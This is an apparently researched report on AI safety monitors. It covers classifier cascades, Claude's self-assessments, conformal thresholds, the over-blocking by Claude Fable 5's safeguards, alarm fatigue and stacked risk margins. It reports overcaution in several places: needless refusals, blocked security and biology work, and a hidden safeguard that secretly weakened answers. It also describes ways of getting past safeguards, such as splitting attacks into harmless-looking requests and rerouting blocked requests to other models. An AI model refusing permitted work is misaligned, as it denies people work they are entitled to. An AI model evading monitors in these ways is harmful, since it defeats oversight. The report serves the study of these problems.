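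The researchers tested this version on machine-generated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase in refusals also depends on how much the classifiers cover. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

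The successor uses a cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures per million attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
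| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. The *probe* in the last design is a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computed while writing its answer, so running it takes almost no extra computation.

The cascades run an oversensitive check first, then a stricter one. In the third design, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. They set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. The small classifier uses a third as much compute per request as the large one but processes every request, so it accounts for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total. That is why replacing it with a probe reduced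 compute so much. The third design uses 5.4 times less compute than the second, but a threefold reduction comes from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from the cascade.

The final design passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier and averages the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe and classifier did better together than two classifiers did, and the lower correlation between their scores helps explain why. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

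Scoring an answer after every token causes more false alarms, because one high score is enough to stop the answer. If each of 500 scores had an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, about 5% of harmless answers would be cut off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single high score doesn't raise the alarm.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computing and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 87% figure compares systems that cover different subjects, use different thresholds and guard different models. In the table's like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the third design had a lower refusal rate than the final one.

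The gain in robustness is also uncertain, much more so than the saving in computing. Attackers found one serious failure in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. If that design were only as robust as the third, they would still have found one or none in that many attempts about half the time.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Claude's assessments of its own conversations, which Zhang and colleagues studied in October 2026, would be a poor way to block requests. Each assessment gives whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that this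 adds less than 2% to the computing.

The assessments catch 78% of cases (94% of high-priority ones) and have a false positive rate of 1%. In the example, that would mean 78 catches and 10,000 false alarms a day, which is worse than setting A on both counts. According to 凤凰网, using the assessments to block requests as they arrived reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic instead runs them in the background, groups the flags by organisation every day, and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team.

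Noisy flags are far more informative when grouped by account. Suppose an account sends 20 requests a day. If all are harmless and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the account will get three or more flags on about one day in 1,000. If five are harmful and the monitor has a 78% chance of catching each one, the account will get at least three flags on about 93% of days. In practice, the errors aren't independent, because a security teacher or a crime novelist may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so someone still has to look at the conversations. In one investigation, Anthropic found and reported more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer.

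The 78% is a share of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, not of all harmful conversations. If that classifier, a language model with detailed instructions, finds 90% of harmful conversations and Claude's assessments miss the other 10%, the real catch rate is 0.9 × 78%, or about 70%. The real rate could also be higher, because the assessments may catch harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and this method counts those as false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

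Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may share that model's blind spots. But its skill seems to extend beyond the examples it learned from. When the researchers removed all the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many such cases. The catch rate depends heavily on the size of the model. At the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, so a developer has to measure it again for every model it releases.

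### Guaranteeing a miss rate

A threshold that gives the right error rates on test data may not give them on new requests. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method of the same name that uses a sample of labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the expected error for the next case.

Suppose the company wants to miss at most 10% of harmful requests and has 1,000 harmful examples that it didn't use for training. It scores them all and chooses the highest threshold for which

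(number of examples missed + 1) / (number of examples + 1) ≤ 10%.

It can miss 99 examples, because 100 / 1,001 is just under 10%. It sets the threshold at the 100th lowest score, and the monitor flags anything at or above that score.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the next harmful request comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the request only if its score lands in one of the lowest 100 places, which has a probability of 100 / 1,001. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, and whatever their distribution. A poor monitor has the same guarantee as a good one but must flag more harmless requests.

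The added 1 is a small deliberate overestimate that counts one more miss than the company observed. Its effect shrinks as the sample grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a general version of this example, in which a designer with 1,000 cases and a 10% target aims for a measured error of 9.91%. With 20 cases, the same target allows only one miss, or 5%. With eight, the estimate is 1/9 even if there are no misses, which is above 10%, so the monitor has to flag everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

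The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With 1,000 examples, there is a nearly 50% chance that the company's threshold will miss slightly more than 10% of harmful requests. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that sets a more cautious threshold by using an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 10%, the company would need a threshold that misses no more than about 84 of the 1,000 examples. The paper suggests this version where a single violation would be very serious and there are enough examples.

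The same method can limit false alarms, using harmless examples. But it can't guarantee limits on both error rates with one threshold, since lowering one rate raises the other. It also doesn't directly minimise the total loss from both kinds of error. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires a loss that never increases as the monitor becomes more cautious, but the total loss first falls and then rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee still holds approximately if the sample is large compared with the number of thresholds the designer tries.

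Harmful examples are harder to collect than harmless ones. To find 1,000 in its own traffic, the company would have to label ten million requests, or ten days of traffic. It will probably use examples that staff or language models have written instead. The guarantee then covers requests like those, which may be easier or harder to detect than the harmful requests real users send.

### When the traffic changes

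The counting argument fails once new requests come from a different source. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful requests of a familiar kind and 55% of those of a newer kind. If 90% of harmful requests are the familiar kind and 10% are the newer kind, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. If the newer kind grows to half of all harmful requests, the rate rises to 30%, even though neither the monitor nor the threshold has changed.

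Cunningham and colleagues' results include a real example, in the harmless direction. They set their first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the designs refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. The first design therefore refused nearly twice as often as the second, although both were set to the same rate.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies this problem in language models that operate other software. With a fixed threshold, violations of the error limit increased as the cases changed more. The paper proposes measuring the change regularly and setting a new threshold when the change is almost large enough to push errors over the limit. Separate thresholds for different kinds of case also worked better than a single threshold when the cases changed. In the example, if the company could tell the two kinds of harmful request apart and kept the miss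 rate for each at or below 10%, the overall miss rate would also stay at or below 10%, whatever the mix. Separate thresholds don't help with a kind of case that nobody has seen before, and the paper's stated guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar software.

Another approach adjusts the threshold continually. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this with conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate without assuming anything about where the cases come from. In a simple version for a 10% miss rate, the company lowers the threshold by nine small steps after each miss and raises it by one after each catch, so the changes cancel out when there are nine catches to every miss. The monitor can still do badly for a while after a sudden change, and the company has to find out when the monitor has missed something.

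Finding the harmful requests that a monitor misses is hard when harm is rare. Under setting A, 20 harmful requests a day go unflagged among more than 998,000 harmless ones. If people check 10,000 unflagged requests at random each day, they will find a miss on about one day in five. They would find more by checking requests that score just below the threshold. About 19,000 requests a day score between B and A, and 15 of them are harmful, so checking 5,000 of those at random would turn up about four. The other five misses score below B, so this search would not find them.

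## Measuring what the extra caution costs

A harmful request that a monitor misses may never be discovered, but users notice false alarms at once and complain. They had many to complain about in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that it said were stricter than ideal. The next five months provide the clearest recent record of how much a wide safety margin disrupts legitimate use, and how much of that disruption better classifiers can remove.

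### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of security organisations and Fable to everyone else. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 handled it instead.

Until then Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic could have waited for a more precise classifier, but it estimated that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks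 or months.

The extra caution soon affected security workers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says other users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. It adds that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 offers one possible reason for the stopped sessions. In the apps, a flagged request went to Opus and the user got a notice, but developers who built their own software on the model got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

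One safeguard was hidden from users. It made Fable less capable for people developing frontier language models, such as those building training pipelines or designing chips. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. The company changed the safeguard so that, like the others, it visibly falls back to an Opus model. A hidden safeguard harms a wrongly flagged user more than a visible one, because the user doesn't know to rephrase the request, switch models or report the mistake, and may rely on a poor answer believing it is the model's best. It also prevents anyone outside the company from counting the false positives.

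On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the classifier's extra caution prevented very little harm, and its main benefit was probably helping to end the export controls.

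Users then complained that the model had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that the model had not changed and the cause was a classifier passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and used the revised version to produce new training data. Most questions about symptoms and lab results no longer trigger a fallback. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

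Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Allowing a kind of request that the classifier used to block reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

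The announcement also describes the 60% as the average reduction in cyber interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two measures can differ. If 80 of 100 interventions are false positives, cutting all interventions by 60% leaves 40, while cutting only the false positives by 60% leaves 52. Similarly, the 85% for biology applied to all biology fallbacks in August, but to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology in September.

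Anthropic is keeping strong safeguards in both fields, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Organisations whose work these safeguards obstruct can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes.

### Whether more harmful requests get through

A company can cut false positives by making a classifier more accurate or by raising its threshold, but raising the threshold lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its biology classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends, and that it checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful content. But the August announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change. If that share had risen from 1% to 3%, the classifier would still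 generally trigger, but three times as many harmful requests would get an answer.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers saturate the company's test of harmful cyber requests. This is reassuring, but if the test contained 500 examples and the classifiers caught them all, they could still miss as many as 0.6% of such requests in general.

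Attack tests also show no sign that the September change weakened the cyber safeguards. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that can call the guarded model up to 400 times, learns when a request has been blocked, and can go back and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried to reproduce known exploits for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests, and never got a complete working one from Fable 5.1 alone. However, none of these tests counts the harmful requests that the safeguards miss in real traffic. Outsiders have much less evidence about the August change in biology, where Anthropic considers the potential harm catastrophic.

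### Counting needless refusals

Researchers began measuring over-caution with lists of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as how to kill a process on a computer, along with 200 similar questions that a model should refuse. Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 80,000 such prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. *FalseReject* (2025) extended the method to 44 categories and found that needless refusal persisted across 29 models.

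By 2026, the leading models had become much better at this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This is the trade-off one would expect from *OR-Bench*.

A good score on such a test can be misleading. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, so the result shows only how often the model itself refuses. It leaves out the separate classifiers between Fable and its users, which caused most of the complaints in 2026. A needless-refusal test has to send its questions through the whole system that people use, and count fallbacks as well as refusals.

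Lists of tricky questions also don't show how often real users have harmless requests blocked. Anthropic's test of defensive coding comes closer. The company sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of those each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. If the grading model and the classifier mistake the same harmless sessions for attacks, though, the test will miss those wrongful blocks.

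Counting blocks in live traffic has a different weakness, because blocked users may leave. Suppose biologists start 1,000 sessions a week and a classifier blocks 90% of them. If 600 of the sessions move to another company's model, the weekly count of blocks falls from 900 to 360. This 60% drop could be mistaken for an improvement, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Running old and new classifiers on the same stored requests avoids this problem.

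### Lost performance and lost time

When a request falls back, the user gets a worse answer, and comparing the same model with and without its safeguards shows how much worse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which models carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the version with the safeguards, scored 55.8%. The safeguards lowered the score by up to 5.1 points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos completed. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

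The loss is

points lost = share of tasks rerouted × (full model's success rate on them − fallback's success rate on them).

A loss of 5.1 points could mean that the safeguards rerouted 10% of the tasks and the fallback scored 51 points worse on those, or that they rerouted 30% and it scored 17 points worse. In the first case it would make sense to find out which tasks were rerouted, while in the second the threshold is probably too low. Some of the loss may also be due to chance. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for a related science benchmark, and with errors that large a difference of five points would not be unusual.

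The measured loss in performance also depends on the scoring rules. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, both Fable models got zero for any task in which the safeguards stepped in. That score is appropriate when the user gets a refusal, but it exaggerates the loss when the user gets a usable answer from Opus.

False alarms disrupt long tasks most, because each step adds another chance of one, just as each token does within an answer. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one. People use the strongest models mainly for long tasks, so a false positive rate measured on single questions can greatly understate how often false alarms disrupt their work. Similarly, a robot whose critic overestimates danger can stay safe but never finish its task.

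A wide margin also saves time, which can offset these losses. Suppose biology accounts for 3% of a model's value to its users, and a fallback answer is worth half as much as a full one. Rerouting all biology questions to the fallback for eight weeks loses 0.03 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.12 weeks of the model's value. Delaying the whole release by eight weeks loses 8 weeks of value, about 67 times as much. Even if biology made up a third of the value, delay would lose six times as much as rerouting.

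This is a good argument for what Anthropic did in June if waiting was the only alternative. Anthropic says the August retraining took several weeks of work. If the company could have done it before the launch, it could have avoided most of the burden on people with everyday medical questions. Anyone assessing a wide margin should therefore ask when the developer started work on the narrower one, as well as how soon the developer released it.

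### Who bears the cost

Anthropic's launch figure, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average that doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users. A 4% rate could mean that each user has a fallback in one session in 25, which is a nuisance, or that 4% of users have one in every session, which makes the product useless to them. The complaints suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, with biologists and security workers affected most. Reporting the rate by occupation or type of work would show these differences.

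Biologists may lose a great deal from the extra caution. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, working with a language-model expert and Mythos 5. Independent experts estimated that the same plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. The same ability makes Anthropic worry about misuse, partly because two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. However, the exercise compares Mythos with no AI, so it overstates what a biologist loses by getting an Opus model instead. The teams also produced plans rather than tested results.

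The verification programmes are meant to give such people their access back, but they also make some wait longer than others. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, so a vaccine researcher in Europe or India could not get access, however harmless the work. In June the company also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, which reduced privacy for business customers who had never triggered a classifier. It has since let eligible customers use Fable without retention and is introducing a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

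Security workers who state their purpose openly can be at a disadvantage. In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers got useful material out of Fable 5.1 by splitting an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational. Those requests left out the target and the overall aim. When the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. An honest defender who explains that she needs to reproduce an exploit to test a fix uses the words the classifier is meant to detect, which an attacker has every reason to leave out.

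Fable also blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. But defenders sometimes lack it too, for instance when they have to check a commercial product, and the rule then blocks their work even though it is right on average.

### Users who move to another model

People who can't get an answer from one model may ask another. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business gains when customers use several models, and one founder's impression is weak evidence of how many left. But his account is plausible, since a developer can switch its software to another model in minutes.

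When harmless users leave, the developer loses revenue and the users lose the better model. When harmful users leave, the safeguards achieve less than their catch rate suggests. What matters is

harm prevented = harm possible with the guarded model − harm possible with the best alternative.

If an attacker can get 90% of the help from a rival model, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, and a 1% threshold for blocking should rise to about 9%. The company's own fallback model counts as an alternative too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

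Attackers can also use two models together. In four of Trajectory Labs' ten sessions, the testers produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable, which would mean Fable added little. A developer can check this by having testers attempt the same tasks with the weaker model alone.

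To measure how many harmless users leave, a developer could switch randomly chosen accounts to a narrower classifier a few weeks before the others and compare how much each group uses the model. Comparing users who were blocked with users who weren't would be less reliable, because these groups do different work and might have left at different rates anyway.

### When people stop heeding the alarm

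Some monitors only raise an alarm, and a person then decides what to do. Frequent false alarms can make that person less likely to act. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their responses to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

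Hospital software has produced similar results outside the laboratory. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose computer system showed them reminders and warnings. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

False alarms may damage trust more than misses do. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer a cursor while an automated aid monitored some gauges for them. An aid that missed faults made the students check the gauges more often themselves. An aid that raised false alarms had the same effect and also slowed their responses to its warnings.

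Even reviewers who look at every flag miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

These miss rates are enough to cancel the gain from a more sensitive monitor. In the example of a million requests a day, moving from setting A to the more sensitive setting B raised the number of harmful requests flagged from 80 to 95 but cut the share of flags that were right from 7.4% to 0.5%. If reviewers miss 16% of the flagged harmful requests under A and 30% under B, as in the image search, they find about 67 under either setting, even though they read almost 19 times as many flags under B. B finds more only if reviewers recognise harmful requests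 more than 84% (80 / 95) as often as they do under A. Reading a conversation differs from searching a picture, so the true loss of attention could be smaller or larger.

Alarm fatigue isn't inevitable. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions between aircraft at US air traffic control centres. About 45% were false, yet they found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alarms were more likely to ignore genuine ones or slower to react to them. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often acted before the alarm. False alarms seem to matter less when people can judge the situation for themselves. Telling people how likely each alarm is to be right may also help. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes warned of ice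 needlessly. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate didn't significantly affect whether they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

Fable's classifiers block requests automatically, so users and developers, rather than reviewers, are the ones who tire of false positives. Someone who has seen a model refuse to discuss a blood test will probably not take its next refusal as a sign of danger. The more false positives developers meet, the more reason they have to write software that retries blocked requests on another model without telling anyone. Once that software is in place, a justified block no longer stops the request or prompts anyone to look at it.

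A company can measure fatigue among its reviewers by slipping known harmful cases into their queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. With 200 planted cases at each setting, a drop in the share recognised from 84% to 70% would be too large to put down to chance. The planted cases should be few compared with the real ones and spread over several weeks. If harmful cases become more common in the queue, reviewers will catch a larger share of them, and the test will understate their fatigue.

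## Keeping inflated figures from misleading other decisions

An inflated risk figure can cause alarm fatigue in people who deal with a monitor directly. It can also mislead people who never see the monitor, because other teams copy the figure into forecasts, budgets and training data. By then, everyone may have forgotten that it was raised on purpose.

### Stacked margins

Suppose a company wants to estimate the yearly damage from one kind of misuse. It multiplies five quantities: how many people will try, how many attempts each will make, the share of attempts that get past the monitor, the share of those that produce a useful answer, and the damage per useful answer. A different team estimates each quantity and, to be safe, reports a value it is 95% sure is not too low.

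Let each quantity be lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile is then e^1.645, or about 5.2 times the median (the middle value). Multiplying the five reported values gives

e^(5 × 1.645) ≈ 3,700 times the median.

As with the buffers in capability tests, the five quantities are unlikely to be that high all at once unless they rise and fall together. If they are independent, the log standard deviation of their product is √5, or about 2.24, and the true 95th percentile is

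e^(2.24 × 1.645) ≈ 40 times the median.

The company wanted a 95% bound but got a figure more than 90 times higher, near the 99.99th percentile. The true damage would exceed that figure about once in 8,500 cases.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this effect "creeping safety". With n equally uncertain lognormal quantities, the stacked figure is √n times as many standard deviations above the median as each input. Stacking two 95th percentiles therefore gives the 99th percentile, and stacking three gives the 99.8th. Analysts can avoid stacking by using Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each quantity, multiply the values, repeat the process many thousands of times and read off the percentile they want. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, saw researchers increasingly turning to this method.

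Small exaggerations compound. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of how US agencies estimated cancer risks, Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that doubling each of five factors that are multiplied together makes the result 32 times too high. They also describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that used only two values for each of three assumptions. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and standard agency procedure would have picked the highest.

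Stacking cautious assumptions can also override a choice that managers have already made. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided that after a hazardous waste site is cleaned up, no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population should face a cancer risk above the agency's goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency's guidance then combined so many cautious assumptions that it required far more protection.

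The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for Britain's nuclear industry, describes an operator that routinely calculated both a worst-case and a best-estimate radiation dose. For internal doses, the worst case was about 200 times higher. The operator reviewed the best estimate and found that it already contained many cautious assumptions and was cautious enough by itself. In another case, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed a system to keep the door locked while fuel was there. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

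### Wrong priorities

Inflating every risk by the same factor would preserve their ranking, but in practice people inflate most where they know least. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, with A twice as dangerous as B. If analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators control the less dangerous substance more strictly.

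An AI company can make the same mistake with its safety staff. Suppose it expects 20 serious fraud cases a year and is confident there will be no more than 25. It expects 5 serious cases of a newer kind of misuse, but can't rule out 60. If it ranks the two by their upper bounds, it will assign its one spare team to the newer kind. If the team could halve either number, it would prevent 2.5 cases a year on average, instead of the 10 it would have prevented by working on fraud. The uncertainty may still be a good reason to spend a few weeks studying the newer kind, because the company might learn that the number is close to 60.

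Something similar nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA was deciding whether to cut the lead in gasoline. The agency estimated that the cut would bring the blood lead of 150,000 children below potentially hazardous levels and possibly prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Critics objected that it might increase benzene, which causes cancer. For benzene, the analysts extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, they counted only effects documented near current levels, and left women out of the heart disease estimate because the key result was statistically significant only in men. Comparing the two figures was therefore misleading, as Nichols and Zeckhauser observe. The lead rule went through, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was under four cancer cases a year from service stations, and partly because further analysis suggested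 that the rule would reduce benzene overall.

People who know that a figure is inflated may also reduce it. If an official divides every estimate by 30, the result will be about right for an estimate that was inflated thirtyfold, but 30 times too low for one that wasn't inflated.

### The dispute over cautious estimates

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report a range of estimates with the probability that each is right, and officials to act on the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes 10. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 100,000, which is about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 10 but almost twice the most likely estimate of 1. They argue that if the public dreads cancer more than other causes of death, officials should give each cancer death more weight instead of exaggerating the number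 of deaths.

They also show that choosing the option with the lower upper bound can increase the risk. One chemical has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second has the higher upper bound, but its average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

In his 1989 reply, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel accepts that cautious estimates can distort rankings, because a worst case is more plausible for some risks than for others. An analyst might assume that someone lives at the fence of a chemical plant, always downwind, which is nearly true at some plants but far from true at others. But he thinks critics overlook errors that make estimates too low. Risk assessments commonly left out indirect exposures, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower,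 and treated everyone as equally sensitive. If 5 of 50 rats develop tumours, the best guess is a 10% risk, but the experiment does little to rule out a risk several times larger.

Finkel also questions the argument about stacking. Many uncertain quantities have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the average far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, for example, the average level of radon (a radioactive gas) was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded that level. According to the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix by one member of an expert committee, a quantity that is uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction has a 95th percentile roughly equal to its mean. Stacking such percentiles would then hardly overestimate the average.

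The exaggeration from stacking therefore depends on how uncertain each input is. In the company's five-factor estimate, where each input has a log standard deviation of 1, the stacked figure is about 300 times the mean, so the long tails don't justify it. They do make the median a poor best estimate, since the mean of the product is 12 times the median.

Studies disagree about how much cautious estimates overstate risk. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 hazardous waste sites in the EPA's Superfund programme. The agency's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times higher than mean inputs did. With mean inputs, clean-up would have become discretionary at over 40% of the sites that required it. Finkel, however, cites a comparison of cautious estimates from animal experiments with the cancer rates of people exposed to the same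 substances. The two agreed fairly well on average, but only about two dozen substances had good enough data to be compared.

Both results can be right. Viscusi and colleagues compared one set of inputs with another, not with actual cancers. The comparison with human data tested only how strongly a substance causes cancer, so an estimate could be accurate on that point and still greatly exaggerate how much of the substance people take in.

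Finkel proposes publishing the whole range of possible values with their probabilities, then choosing openly how cautious to be. When the EPA reconsidered the solvent methylene chloride, it cut its risk estimate by a factor of 9. According to a later analysis, the agency would have had to raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to keep it at the 95th percentile. Officials who remove a safety margin without calculating its size can therefore remove far too much. Finkel and his opponents disagree about which figure to act on, but they agree that a single inflated number isn't enough.

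### Blocked requests and missing outcomes

The engineers with the locked door could discover their mistake by bringing fuel up the ramp, but a company that blocks a request never finds out what the user would have done with the answer. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

Suppose the company gets 1,000 requests about network scanning each week. Its monitor correctly estimates that each has a 2% chance of being harmful. The company multiplies this by five to get 10%, and blocks them all. Later it retrains the monitor on its own records. If it leaves out the blocked requests, the new monitor has to extrapolate from other requests to judge network scanning. If it labels every blocked request as harmful, the new monitor's estimate rises towards 100%, and the old monitor's correct estimate of 2% looks fifty times too low.

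The error can then spread. Questions about firewall logs resemble questions about network scanning, so the retrained monitor is likely to give them higher estimates too. The multiplier pushes some of these estimates over the threshold, and the next round of training treats those questions as harmful. Underestimates are easier to discover, because people eventually notice some of the harm.

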